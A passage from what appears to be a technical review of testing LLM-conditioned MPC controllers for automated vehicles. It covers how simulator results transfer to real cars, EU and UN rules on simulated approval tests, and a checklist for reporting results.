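More runs reduce statistical uncertainty but don't correct errors in the simulator. If a wet road in CARLA has more grip than a real one, the simulated stopping distances will be too short no matter how many runs there are.

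There is little evidence yet on how well LLM-conditioned MPC transfers to full-size cars. Wang and colleagues leave real-world tests to future work. Yang and colleagues say that a real car would need friction values checked on real surfaces and a VLM that works despite the difference between simulated and real images. In the study by Sha and colleagues, engineers had tried the fixed-weight MPC on a real vehicle, but LanguageMPC itself ran only in SUMO.

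Related studies give reason for caution in applying results from one simulation to a real vehicle or another simulation. The Toyota Corolla in *DrivingBench* was slow to steer from a standstill, a delay that simple vehicle models leave out. In the roll-to-roll factory study, moving the same controller to a simulation with different friction raised the tension error sixfold.

### What regulators ask of simulated tests

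The 2022 EU regulation on EUR-Lex, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March 2026, does not allow a fully automated vehicle to be approved on simulation alone. The approval authority must also carry out or witness physical tests. In one of them, the vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more, much like in VLM-CASE's hardest scenarios.

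The manufacturer may use simulation for situations that are difficult to stage on a track or road, but has to compare the simulated results with physical tests and justify any remaining difference. For VLM-CASE, that would mean comparing simulated stopping distances with those measured on real wet and snowy surfaces, and checking the VLM's labels on real photographs. The authority also simulates faults in individual components to see how the vehicle reacts. Replacing the language model's answers with bad ones is the same kind of test.

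If a simulation contains random elements, EU rules require the manufacturer to measure how much they vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. This is hard with a language model on a company's servers, because the model may answer the same question differently the next day, or the company may replace it. If the tester records every answer and when it arrived, they can repeat the run without calling the model again.

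In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools are credible and that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also combine simulation with track tests and trials on real roads, and keep monitoring the vehicles after launch. *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (Connected Automated Driving) adds that the draft required a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. This approach is more realistic than requiring 275 million miles of driving before the first sale, but it depends heavily on the quality of the argument.

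GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from that month that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Details of the new rules are still under discussion. In October, the UK pointed out that some requirements had no matching assessment. The US is working on voluntary guidance instead and is collecting comments until July 2027.

### A reporting checklist

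A published test of an LLM-conditioned MPC should state:

- the number of runs, distinct scenarios and repeats, and whether the researchers fixed these in advance
- collisions and other failures as counts, with a 95% upper bound wherever the count is zero
- the definition of success, and when a run ends
- which runs each average includes, with the worst value next to the mean
- results for each scene, so that others can compare planners scene by scene
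- every part of a composite score, and whether collisions are in it
- how often the solver found no plan, how often the fallback started and how long it lasted
- the language model's version, settings and full instructions, with a log of its answers and their delays
- how the controller performed with bad answers and with none
- which parts of the simulator the researchers checked against a real vehicle, and how large the differences were
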